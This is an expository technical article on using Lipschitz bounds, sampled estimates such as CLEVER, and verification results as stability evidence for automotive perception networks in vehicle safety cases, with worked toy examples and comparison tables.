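# Lipschitz bounds as evidence of output stability for neural perception networks in vehicle safety approval

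## Perception networks, Lipschitz constants and vehicle approval

A Lipschitz constant limits how far a function's output can move when its input changes by a given amount. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying condition to an 1864 study of Fourier series by the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Researchers now apply the constant to neural networks, including those that interpret camera and lidar data in vehicles. It appeals to vehicle manufacturers because one number can cover infinitely many inputs, while a test drive covers only the inputs encountered on it. Stable output alone does not make a vehicle safe, and the constant's value as evidence depends on how the manufacturer obtained it and which inputs it covers.

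### What a perception network takes in and puts out

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as boxes around other road users, a class for every pixel, or the position of the lane. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that camera images for such networks often have millions of pixels, and that engineers commonly rescale each pixel value to lie between 0 and 1. The output can be just a few numbers. In "mediated" perception, the system extracts objects and lane markings, and other software uses these to work out where the car can go. In "direct" perception, the network itself produces output that a controller can use. Cheng and colleagues examined a direct perception network from Audi that computes the next waypoint and orientation for the vehicle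 to follow, as a standby for a conventional system.

A controller steers by these few numbers. If a slight change in the light moves the reported lane position by half a metre, the controller may correct an error that does not exist. A great many trained networks are this sensitive to some small changes in their input. Brau and colleagues describe perturbations too small to see on a display that displace an object detector's boxes or make them collapse. They add that small harmful perturbations rarely occur by chance. That is reassuring for ordinary driving, but it also means that a test campaign will probably not find them, and passing a test guarantees nothing about untested perturbations.

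The manufacturer has to deal with this before the vehicle goes on sale. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That use includes the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The June 2026 UN regulation on automated driving builds on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under type approval, an authority decides before sale whether a vehicle type meets the applicable rules. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies this itself and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) approves nothing in advance, according to NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor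 Vehicle Equipment*.

### A network with one input

Real perception networks are too large to check by hand, so it helps to have a toy one. Suppose a network reads a single brightness value x between 0 and 1 and returns the car's lateral offset in metres:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 50·ReLU(x − 0.60) − 50·ReLU(x − 0.61)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most familiar building block of neural networks, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Below a brightness of 0.60, only the first term is active, and the offset rises by 1 m per unit of brightness. Between 0.60 and 0.61, the second term is also active and the slope is 51. Above 0.61, the third term cancels the slope added by the second, and the total slope is 1 again. The steep section covers one hundredth of the input range.

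This network must keep the offset from moving by more than 0.10 m when brightness changes by up to 0.02. The 0.02 is the perturbation radius, usually written ε, which is the largest input change that a stability claim covers. The 0.10 m is the tolerance. Output stability means that the output moves by no more than the tolerance for every input change up to ε.

The network fails the requirement at x = 0.60, where its output is 0.60 m. At x = 0.62 the output is 0.62 + 50·0.02 − 50·0.01 = 1.12 m, so a permitted change in brightness has moved the offset by 0.52 m, more than five times the tolerance. That is about two-thirds of the 0.8 m that a car 1.9 m wide has on either side in the middle of a 3.5 m lane. The requirement fails only at brightness values between about 0.582 and 0.628, less than 5 per cent of the range.

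A certificate is a computed perturbation radius within which a given output provably stays within its tolerance. For this network, a certificate at x = 0.30 can be as large as 0.10, because the strip is far away and the slope is 1. At x = 0.60, it can be no larger than 0.10/51, or just under 0.002.

A Lipschitz bound does not show whether the offset is correct. A network that returned 0 m for every image would be perfectly stable, whatever the true offset. Brau and colleagues make the same point about classifiers. If the network is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong for nearby inputs.

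### The constant and its norms

A region is the set of inputs for which somebody estimates or proves a constant, for example all images within a given distance of a recorded frame. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define the local Lipschitz constant of f on a region X as

L(f, X) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs x ≠ y in X

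where "sup" stands for the smallest number that none of these ratios exceeds. If X is the whole input space, L is the global Lipschitz constant. Either way it is the smallest L for which the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. On the range [0, 1] the brightness network has the constant 51. On [0, 0.60] its local constant is 1, and on [0.55, 0.65] it is 51 again. Shrinking a region can only lower the constant or leave it alone, which is a good reason for working locally: a global constant also covers pixel patterns that no camera on a road would ever record.

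The word "local" has a second use. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) measures every change from one fixed nominal input instead of comparing all pairs of inputs in the region. For a nominal brightness of 0.59 and a region from 0.57 to 0.61, the steepest ratio measured from 0.59 is 0.52/0.02 = 26, while the steepest over all pairs is 51. The lower figure is valid for changes to that one frame, but it does not cover changes between two neighbouring inputs if neither is the nominal one. A reader of a test report needs to know which convention produced the figure.

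The double bars in the formula are norms, which measure the size of a change. The common ones are the p-norms, set out in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). A p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 this is ordinary distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest absolute value of any entry. The p-norms all agree for a single brightness value but differ greatly for an image. If every value in an image of one million values changes by 0.01, the size of the change is 0.01 in the ∞-norm and 0.01 times the square root of a million, or 10, in the 2-norm. A claim with "ε = 0.01" therefore covers a uniform dimming of the picture in the ∞-norm but almost no change in the 2-norm. For this image, anyone who converts a constant from the 2-norm to the ∞-norm on the input side without further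 information must multiply it by up to 1,000.

A Lipschitz constant means very little unless its units are stated along with its norms and region. If the engineers had left pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the same network would have a constant 255 times smaller but be no more stable. The Audi network returns a position and an orientation, so a single norm over both adds metres to angles. It makes more sense to bound each output separately, which the method in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) allows.

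### From pairs of inputs to slopes

Most methods look at slopes because comparing all pairs of inputs is awkward. For a function with many inputs and outputs, the slope at a point is a matrix called the Jacobian, which holds the partial derivative of each output with respect to each input. Its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small input change, in the norms already chosen. Over a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the largest Jacobian norm is the local Lipschitz constant. This is because the change in output between x and y cannot exceed the largest Jacobian norm along the line between them times the distance from x to y.

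ReLU networks have kinks where the slope is undefined. In the brightness network, these are at 0.60 and 0.61. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) use Rademacher's theorem that a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere, so they can take the largest norm of the derivative over the points where it exists. At the kinks, Jordan and Dimakis use Clarke's generalized Jacobian, which contains the limits of nearby slopes and everything between them. At x = 0.60, it is the set of all values from 1 to 51. Software can return a slope outside the generalized Jacobian. In Jordan and Dimakis's example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, but PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at zero. They also prove that this error does not occur in a ReLU network for almost every choice of weights.

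If a region is not convex, its largest slope can be smaller than its Lipschitz constant. If the strip from 0.60 to 0.61 is removed from the brightness range, the slope is 1 at every remaining point. But the offset still jumps by 0.51 m between just below 0.60 and just above 0.61, a distance of 0.01, so the constant is still 51. Jordan and Dimakis state their version of the theorem for any open set, which is too broad, though the polytopes to which they apply it are convex. Luo and colleagues state the convexity condition explicitly. The problem can arise in practice if a test team drops awkward inputs from a region and then reports the largest slope among the rest.

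### Three numbers under one name

Papers and test reports use "the Lipschitz constant" for three different things. The first is the true constant, as defined above. The second is a sampled estimate, the largest slope observed across finitely many inputs. This estimate can't exceed the true constant, but it may fall below it because the function may be steeper between the samples. The third is a proved upper bound, a value proved to be no smaller than the true constant. A method is sound if it never reports a value below the true constant.

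In the brightness network, the sampled estimate and the proved upper bound are both far from the true Lipschitz constant of 51. The slope is 1 at every sampled point (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95) because none of them lies in the strip. Adding the constants of the three terms, 1 + 50 + 50, gives an upper bound of 101 because the sum doesn't account for the partial cancellation between the last two terms.

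Jordan and Dimakis compared the three on two networks small enough for the Lipschitz constant to be computed exactly. The first classified handwritten digits as 1s or 7s and had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Its constant was computed over an ∞-norm ball of size 0.1. The second had 10 inputs and was trained on artificial data, and its constant was computed over the unit hypercube. The errors are relative to the exact constant.

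| Method in the comparison by Jordan and Dimakis | Kind of number | Error, digits | Error, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm at random points | Sampled estimate | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients | Sampled estimate | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP, mixed-integer programming | True constant | 0% | 0% |
| LipLP, a linear relaxation of LipMIP | Proved upper bound | +39% | +362% |
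| Product of layer norms | Proved upper bound | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER's estimate was too low for one network and too high for the other. Because the estimate is extrapolated, it can exceed the true maximum slope, which the largest observed slope cannot do. But a method that overestimates the maximum for one network may still underestimate it for another, so CLEVER's estimate can't be treated as an upper bound.

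The terms used in the field do not reliably show whether a value is a proved upper bound. Xu and Sivaranjani call their values "estimates" in the title, although these are proved upper bounds, and they warn that approximations by automatic differentiation are not proved bounds. Scaman and Virmaux list results from Greedy SeqLip among their upper bounds, although the method searches for a maximum by gradient ascent and may stop short of it. They found the resulting error to be at most 1 per cent wherever they could check. Jordan and Dimakis classify SeqLip as a heuristic, which is the better label for a safety case, because a small error on the networks that could be checked is decent evidence about the method but does not prove a bound for the network in the car.

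One observed pair of inputs, such as 0.60 and 0.62, is enough to show that a requirement fails, but no number of samples that meet it can show that it always holds. A proved upper bound can show this. If the bound is too large to do so, the network may still meet the requirement.

### Why not compute the true constant?

Nobody knows how to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a full-size network. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof reduces a known hard problem, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, to computing the constant of a suitable network. They worked in the 2-norm, and Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extended the result to every p-norm in *Parameterized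 Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

Even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with three layers. The obvious exact method lists every region where the network is linear and takes the steepest slope. Its running time grows roughly as n to the power (ℓ − 1)d for n hidden neurons, d inputs and ℓ layers, and d is in the millions for a camera network. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact method can do essentially better.

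*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 (an error of about 5 per cent) for the Lipschitz constant of a deep ReLU network, even one with a single input and a single output. The difficulty comes from depth. Two ReLUs can fold the interval [0, 1] in half, and each further layer that repeats the fold doubles the number of linear pieces, so 20 layers produce more than a million.

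These results concern the worst case, so some networks can still be analyzed exactly. LipMIP took an average of 69 seconds for the digit network, which has 60 hidden neurons, though Jordan and Dimakis themselves think it unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers. Some methods are both fast and sound, but their bounds are not tight on every network. The brightness network is easy to analyze because it is shallow. Its three ReLUs divide the input range into three pieces, and adding up the weights gives their slopes of 1, 51 and 1.

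## From a Lipschitz bound to a claim about the output

Suppose a manufacturer has a proven upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of its perception network over some region. The claims that L can support depend on the type of output. For a lane position, stability follows from L in one line, and for a class label it takes a short proof. For a list of detected objects, L alone is not enough to establish stability.

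### Numbers

Let x be a recorded frame and δ a change of size at most ε. If x and x + δ both lie in the region, then

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖ ≤ L·ε

so a waypoint or a lane offset moves by at most L·ε. Conversely, for a tolerance τ, the output stays within tolerance for every change up to τ/L. For the brightness network, an engineer who had only the upper bound of 101 would get a radius of just under 0.001, about half of what the true constant allows. The claim would still be true, but it would cover half as much.

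The bound applies only if both inputs lie in the region. On [0.50, 0.60] the brightness network has a local constant of 1. This region extends 0.05 to either side of x = 0.55, so the bound supports a radius of only 0.05 there, even though τ/L is 0.10. A radius of 0.10 would include a brightness of 0.65, where the offset is 1.15 m and differs by 0.60 m from its value at 0.55. If the region is a ball of radius r around a frame, the certified radius is the smaller of r and τ/L.

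Two disturbed versions of one frame, such as two images of a stationary scene with different sensor noise, can also be up to 2ε apart. Their outputs can then differ by up to 2·L·ε. This matters if the controller reacts to the change from one image to the next.

### Labels

A classifier computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest score. The scores change continuously, but the label jumps where the top two scores cross. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier that assigns more than one label therefore cannot be Lipschitz, so L has to be a Lipschitz bound for the score function F.

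Let y be the winning class and M the margin, meaning the winner's score minus the runner-up's. When the input changes by δ, the scores change by a vector Δ, and the lead of y over another class j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. This is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has one entry of 1, one entry of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2·‖Δ‖, which is at most √2·L·‖δ‖. The lead over every other class starts at M or more. The label therefore cannot change as long as

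‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L)

in the Euclidean norm. Brau and colleagues also allow equality, but at exactly that distance the two scores can tie, and the label then depends on how the software breaks ties.

For example, a classifier might read a 32 × 32 colour crop of a traffic light and return 3.2 for red, 1.8 for amber and 0.4 for green. The margin is 1.4. If L is 1, the certified radius is 1.4/√2, or 0.99. The crop has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by one grey level out of 255 is a Euclidean change of √3,072/255, about 0.22. The answer is therefore guaranteed to stay "red" under a uniform shift of four grey levels, but not five. If the best provable bound is 5, the radius falls to 0.20, which is too small to cover a uniform shift of even one grey level.

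If the input and the scores are both measured in the p-norm, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The maximum norm gives a factor of 2, because one score can fall by the full L·ε while another rises by as much. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, reaches the same kind of conclusion from intervals. The label is constant in a region if the lowest score the winning class can have there exceeds the highest score any other class can have. The intervals F_k(x) ± L·ε give the factor of 2 again, but a verification tool can often prove narrower intervals for one region without a Lipschitz constant. Bounding the slope of the difference F_y − F_j directly can also give a tighter result, because changes shared by the two scores cancel, whereas a bound on the whole score vector counts both. For a segmentation network, which labels every pixel,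 the same argument applies to each pixel.

### Lists of objects

Detectors usually propose many more boxes than there are objects. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual clean-up, non-maximum suppression. The software first discards every box whose score is below a threshold. It then reports the box with the highest remaining score, removes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats these two steps until no boxes are left. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

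Both the threshold and the removal step are discontinuous. With a threshold of 0.50 and L·ε = 0.01, a pedestrian's box that scores 0.505 can drop to 0.495 and disappear from the list. Removal can change the list in less expected ways. Suppose three boxes of equal height are each 100 pixels wide, with left edges at 0, 30 and 60 pixels. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 70/130, about 0.54, and the outer two have an IoU of 40/160, which is 0.25. Suppose also that the software removes boxes above an IoU of 0.4, the setting that Chiang and colleagues used.

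If the middle box scores 0.81, the left one 0.80 and the right one 0.70, the middle box eliminates both of the others, and the vehicle detects one object. If a disturbance lowers the middle score to 0.80 and raises the left one to 0.81, the left box eliminates only the middle one. The right box remains, so the vehicle detects two objects, although no score has changed by more than 0.01 and no box has moved.

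Near-ties like this are normal. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) explains that neighbouring image windows get similar scores because a robust function gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and that the usual training deliberately encourages several high-scoring boxes per object. A low Lipschitz constant does not remove these ties and may make them more common.

A manufacturer could still prove that the list is stable around a particular frame, but it would have to show that no score can cross the threshold, no two heavily overlapping boxes can swap rank, and no overlap can cross its own limit. Near-ties are common, so this proof would probably fail on many ordinary frames. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) limits the Lipschitz constant in most of a detector's layers but leaves the part that computes the box coordinates unconstrained and the clean-up unchanged. It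 reports how well the detector withstands attacks but offers no certificate. According to the paper, researchers have certified Lipschitz networks for classification and segmentation but not yet for object detection.

### What verification has proved about detectors

Existing proofs cover less than the final list, or apply to a modified detector. In the object detection benchmark of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a tool succeeds if it shows that at least one raw box still predicts the same object with a score above the threshold. The object then stays in the raw output, but phantom boxes may appear, and a different box may survive the clean-up. Even for this limited property, the team that proposed the benchmark, which also develops the verification tool α,β-CROWN, used a cut-down network that reads images of 52 × 52 pixels and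 proposes 845 boxes. *ROSAR* (2024), which uses sonar images, requires a single box to keep the same class and a score above the threshold. It describes verifying real-sized detectors as infeasible in most cases.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe et al., 2024) bounds the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, measured as intersection over union (IoU). A standard tool computes an interval for each of the four box coordinates. The IoU falls as any coordinate moves away from its true value, so the box with the lowest IoU has every coordinate at one end of its interval, leaving only 16 boxes to check.

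A Lipschitz bound can also supply the intervals. Suppose that L·ε is 5 pixels for each coordinate and that the prediction is exact on the undisturbed frame. At worst, a 100 × 100 pixel box shrinks to 90 × 90, giving an IoU of 0.81, and a 20 × 20 box shrinks to 10 × 10, giving an IoU of 0.25. A common requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5, so the same pixel bound is sufficient for a near object, whose box is large, but not for a distant one. Cohen and colleagues saw this pattern in their aircraft example, where a small runway-detection network was unstable when the aircraft was too far away.

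For that network, they proved 97.2 per cent of the boxes stable when every value could change independently by 0.0004, and 27.8 per cent at 0.0008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0008 is a fifth of a grey level. When the whole image could only become uniformly brighter, they proved 94.4 per cent stable at 0.004, ten times the first change. With a cruder bound on the IoU, they proved only 25.0 per cent stable at 0.0004. The boxes without a proof may well be stable too. The network returns exactly one box, so there is no clean-up to verify.

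Chiang and colleagues certified the whole pipeline, including the clean-up, by treating it as a black box. They add random noise to the image 2,000 times, run the detector on each copy, line up the resulting boxes and report the median of each coordinate. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 and a Euclidean perturbation of up to 0.36, the median must stay between about the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the coordinate's values under noise, even if the detector itself is unstable. The proof relies on a Lipschitz bound for a rescaled version of the probability that the noisy output stays below a given value.

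The results were weak when measured by average precision, a score that penalizes both missed and false detections. The plain detector reached 48.7 per cent on undisturbed images, the smoothed one reached about 32 per cent, and the certified figure was about 4 per cent. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered the share of objects it found by only 1.1 per cent, so the bound is probably loose. The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, which takes 2,000 runs per image, but not to the underlying detector on its own.

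### One grey level in two norms

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists dozens of attacks on neural networks, nearly all of which limit the size of the change in the Euclidean or the maximum norm. The choice of norm affects how small L must be to meet the 0.10 m tolerance. A one-megapixel image with three colour channels has 3,000,000 values. If each value changes by one grey level, the Euclidean size of the change is √3,000,000/255, or about 6.8. The requirement L·ε ≤ 0.10 m then limits L as follows.

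| | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a change of one grey level everywhere | about 6.8 | about 0.004 |
| Largest L that keeps the offset within 0.10 m | about 0.015 m per unit | 25.5 m per unit |
| Other changes of the same size or less | a patch of 100 × 100 pixels changed by 10 grey levels; 15 pixels turned from black to white | only changes of at most one grey level in every value |

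The Euclidean limit is stricter. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule for converting a constant from one norm to another. For three million values, the factor is about 1,732, which turns 0.0147 into 25.5, so any network that meets the Euclidean limit also meets the other one.

The reverse does not hold, because a network can meet the maximum-norm limit and miss the Euclidean one. A network that returns 25.5 m times the average brightness of the image has a constant of 25.5 in the maximum norm and 0.0147 in the Euclidean norm, so it just meets both limits. A network that returns 25.5 m times the value of a single pixel channel has a constant of 25.5 in both norms, so it meets the maximum-norm limit but misses the Euclidean one by a factor of about 1,700. The maximum-norm claim is enough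 for a manufacturer worried only about faint changes all over the image, but one worried about strong changes in a small part of it needs the Euclidean claim.

Published radii need the same translation. Lébé and colleagues tested their detector on KITTI, a set of road scenes, at 1024 × 1024 pixels and a Euclidean radius of 1.0. The detector kept an average precision of 70.4 per cent under an attack on the box coordinates, compared with 27.5 per cent for the standard detector. A perturbation of that radius changes each pixel by about a seventh of one grey level if it is spread evenly over the image, but it can change a patch of 14 × 14 pixels by ten grey levels if it is concentrated there.

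### The full form of a claim

The claim "the network is robust to perturbations of 0.01" is too incomplete to check. The table lists the parts of a complete claim and compares an invented example for a lane-offset network with the claim made by Chiang and colleagues. Their claim includes nearly all of the parts.

| Part | Lane-offset network (invented) | Smoothed detector of Chiang and colleagues |
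|---|---|---|
| Network version | Release 4.2, with pixel values scaled to 0–1 | YOLOv3 with a denoiser and the median of 2,000 runs; removal above an IoU of 0.4 |
| Region | All images within the radius of one of 10,000 listed frames | All images within the radius of one of 5,000 test images |
| Norm | Maximum norm for the image, metres for the offset | Euclidean norm for the image, IoU for the boxes |
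| Radius | 1/255 | 0.36 |
| Tolerance | Offset moves by at most 0.10 m | IoU with the true box above 0.5, label unchanged |
| Kind of bound | Proved upper bound of 25 m per unit | Percentile bounds estimated from random samples |
| Confidence | Not applicable, because no sampling is involved | 99.999 per cent for the bounds on each coordinate |

The version of the network has to include its post-processing settings, such as the score threshold, as well as its weights. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports attacks on detectors at several score thresholds. For the detector GDINO-Tiny, 4.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded at a threshold of 0.1 and 81.2 per cent at 0.4. An engineer who raises the threshold to remove false alarms may therefore invalidate a robustness figure without retraining the network.

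If L is a sampled estimate, the manufacturer cannot say that the output shifts by "at most" the calculated amount, only that it found no larger shift among the inputs it tried. The tolerance should depend on how the vehicle uses the output, since a shift of 0.10 m may be harmless on a wide road but too large beside a barrier.

The 99.999 per cent confidence in the table is the probability that random sampling has produced a valid bound for one coordinate in one image. The 97.2 per cent that Cohen and colleagues report is the share of boxes they could prove stable in a small set of selected synthetic images. Neither figure is the probability that the detector will be stable on the next image from the road.

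### Stable and still wrong

A claim can be complete in all these respects even if the offset it covers is wrong. If the frame is labelled and the error on it is e, the error anywhere within the radius is at most e + L·ε, provided that the perturbation does not change the true value. With a measured error of 0.04 m and L·ε = 0.10 m, the offset is wrong by at most 0.14 m in that region. This bound depends on the label, and a vehicle on the road has no labels. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer while the model runs. For test sets, researchers use certified robust accuracy, the share of labelled inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the required radius is certified.

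Cohen and colleagues state the proviso about the true value as an assumption that their perturbations do not move the true box. This is reasonable for tiny changes of brightness but can fail for a large Euclidean radius. A distant pedestrian who is 10 pixels wide and 20 pixels high takes up 600 values in a colour image. If each value differs from the background by 64 grey levels, painting the pedestrian out is a Euclidean change of √600·64/255, or about 6.1. Changing every value in a one-megapixel colour image by one grey level is a larger change, about 6.8. A detector whose list of objects provably stayed the same within a radius of 6.8 would therefore have to be wrong about either the original image or the one without the pedestrian. In the maximum norm, painting the pedestrian out is a change of 64/255, far outside a radius of 1/255.

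Other methods address correctness more directly. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) offers a statistical guarantee on how often errors occur across images, not on the worst perturbation of any one image. Cheng and colleagues tried to prove properties that relate the output to the scene. They trained a second network to recognize conditions such as a road bending to the right. They could then prove that the Audi network never suggests steering to the far left on such a road, assuming that its internal values stay within the range recorded on the training data. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead. The successful proof applies only to bends that the second network recognizes.

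## Estimating the constant from samples

All the radii and tolerances above depend on a value for L. The easiest way to get one is to run the network on many inputs and record how steeply its output changes. This works for networks of any size, and the simplest version does not need the weights. However, a sampled estimate cannot prove that a requirement holds. Some estimators also attach a probability to the result, but a safety case that quotes this probability depends on the assumptions behind it.

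### Slopes between pairs and slopes at points

The most direct method follows the definition of the constant. An engineer draws N inputs from the region, runs the network on each, and takes the steepest slope between any two of them:

max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, over all pairs i ≠ j

For the brightness network, the ten samples used earlier (0.05, 0.15 and so on) give 45 pairs. The steepest pair is 0.55 and 0.65, where the offset rises from 0.55 m to 1.15 m, a slope of 6. This is far below the true constant of 51, but it shows that the offset jumps somewhere between the two samples. A pair with one input on each side of the strip includes the whole jump, however narrow the strip is.

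Pairs lose this advantage when the function has many inputs. For example, the function that returns the mean brightness of a grey image with one million pixels has a constant of 0.001 in the Euclidean norm. Two images with random pixel values lie about 408 apart, and their means typically differ by about 0.0004. The slope between them is about one millionth, a thousandth of the true constant, because hardly any of the difference between the images lies in the one direction that changes the mean. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) gives a general bound. For a function with constant k on a d-dimensional unit cube, the probability that a random pair has a slope above t·k is at most 5·exp(−c·d·t²), for some fixed c > 0.

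Sampling gradients avoids this problem. The gradient is the Jacobian of a single output, and ordinary training software computes it in one backward pass. For the mean-brightness function, a single gradient gives the constant exactly.

An engineer who measures the input change with the p-norm has to measure the gradient with the q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). If the input change is measured with the maximum norm, this means adding up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the mean brightness of a million-pixel image, each entry is one millionth and the sum is 1, so an engineer who took the largest entry instead would understate the constant by a factor of a million.

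A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one point. All ten samples above have a slope of 1, so their gradients do not show the jump that the pairs revealed. Even with 100 samples drawn uniformly from the brightness range, the probability that all of them miss the strip is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

### Extrapolating from the largest slopes

The largest sampled slope usually underestimates the Lipschitz constant, but the distribution of the largest slopes may show by how much. Suppose the slopes in a region are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The largest of 99 random slopes is then 9.9 on average. If an engineer draws many batches of 99 and records the maximum of each, most of the maxima fall just below 10. The probability that a batch maximum is at most y is (y/10)⁹⁹, which is close to exp(−99·(10 − y)/10) when y is near 10. Fitting a curve of this form to the maxima gives an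 estimate of the upper limit, which is 10 here, even if no sampled slope reaches it.

Extreme value theory extends this to other distributions. Under the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the suitably rescaled maxima approach any smooth distribution as the batches grow, it belongs to one of three families, known as Gumbel, Fréchet and reverse Weibull. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint a:

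P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

Here b sets the scale and c sets the shape. In the example, a is 10, b is 10/99 and c is 1. The estimator fits all three to the batch maxima and uses the fitted a as its estimate of the Lipschitz constant. According to Weng and colleagues, G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang did this in 1996 for functions of one variable, using slopes between pairs of points.

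Weng and colleagues adapted the idea to image classifiers by sampling gradients. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), estimates how much an image can change before its predicted label changes. For an image x₀, they define the lead as the network's output for the predicted class minus its output for another class j. They draw 1,024 points in a ball of radius R around x₀, compute the gradient of the lead at each, and keep the largest gradient norm. They do this for 500 batches and fit the reverse Weibull curve to the 500 maxima. If M is the lead at x₀ and â is the fitted endpoint, the score for class j is the smaller of M/â and R.

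The CLEVER experiments set R to 5 and used 500 batches of 1,024 gradients, or 512,000 gradients per score. On a graphics card of the time, one batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, then a leading classifier. At that rate, 500 batches would have taken about 74 minutes for one image and one rival class, although 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score. CLEVER attracted interest because no proof method of the period could handle networks of that size.

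The natural way to check an estimate is to run an attack, an optimization that searches for the smallest input change that alters the label. The size of any such change it finds is an upper bound on the true safe radius. The table gives averages in the Euclidean norm for attacks that target the runner-up class. The last column uses Wood and Zhang's slopes between pairs of points instead of gradients.

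| Network tested by Weng and colleagues | Change found by attack | CLEVER | Pair slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, seven-layer convolutional network | 1.50 | 0.99 | 7.92 |
| Small photographs, seven-layer convolutional network | 0.19 | 0.12 | 2.20 |
| Small photographs, one hidden layer | 0.26 | 0.60 | 4.95 |
| Large photographs, Inception-v3 | 0.29 | 0.23 | not computed |

The pair slopes give radii between five and nineteen times too large, as the mean-brightness example would suggest. CLEVER does much better, but its average radius for the network with one hidden layer is more than double the change the attack needed. Its average is also too large, by a smaller factor, in four other combinations of network and target class out of 33. For individual images, the CLEVER radius for Inception-v3 was larger than a successful attack in 15 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the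 target class, and in each of those cases the fitted endpoint was certainly below the true constant. For the other two large networks, the figure was at most 4 per cent. In the maximum norm, it was zero for all three networks, and the scores were many times smaller than the changes the attacks needed.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the maxima follow a reverse Weibull curve, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions. They set the test to reject a correct curve 5 per cent of the time. In 65 of 66 combinations of network, norm and target class, it rejected the curve less often than that, and in many it never did. However, they fitted the curve to the same maxima they tested it on, which makes the standard test too lenient. A good fit to the observed maxima is also weak evidence about the endpoint, which lies beyond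 them.

### Adding a margin to the fitted endpoint

CLEVER uses the fitted endpoint with no allowance for error in the fit. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) adds such an allowance. Its method requires the Lipschitz constant of the error a neural network makes when predicting a robot's next state. The robot's true dynamics are unknown, so there is no formula for this error and the constant must be estimated from samples. A manufacturer has the full formula of its perception network, so it can analyze that formula instead of sampling.

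Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of random input pairs and record the steepest slope, then repeat for many batches.
2. Fit a reverse Weibull curve to these maxima, which gives an endpoint γ and its standard error ξ.
3. Run the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and report failure if it rejects the curve.
4. Otherwise return γ + z·ξ, where z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with the chosen probability ρ.

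With ρ = 0.975, z is 1.96. For a simulated quadrotor, the endpoint was 0.205 and the margin was 0.011, so the estimate was 0.216. The planner needs three such constants. If each estimate is high enough with probability 0.975, and the samples are independent, all three are high enough with probability 0.975³, or about 0.93.

Knuth and colleagues state that this probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches, because the extreme value theorem describes only that limit. The probability also depends on the reverse Weibull family being the right one, which the test can reject but cannot confirm. The margin covers only the error in fitting the curve, and that error does not always follow a normal distribution. In the example with slopes between 0 and 10, if the shape is held at its correct value of 1, the best-fitting endpoint is the largest maximum observed, which can be too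 low but never too high.

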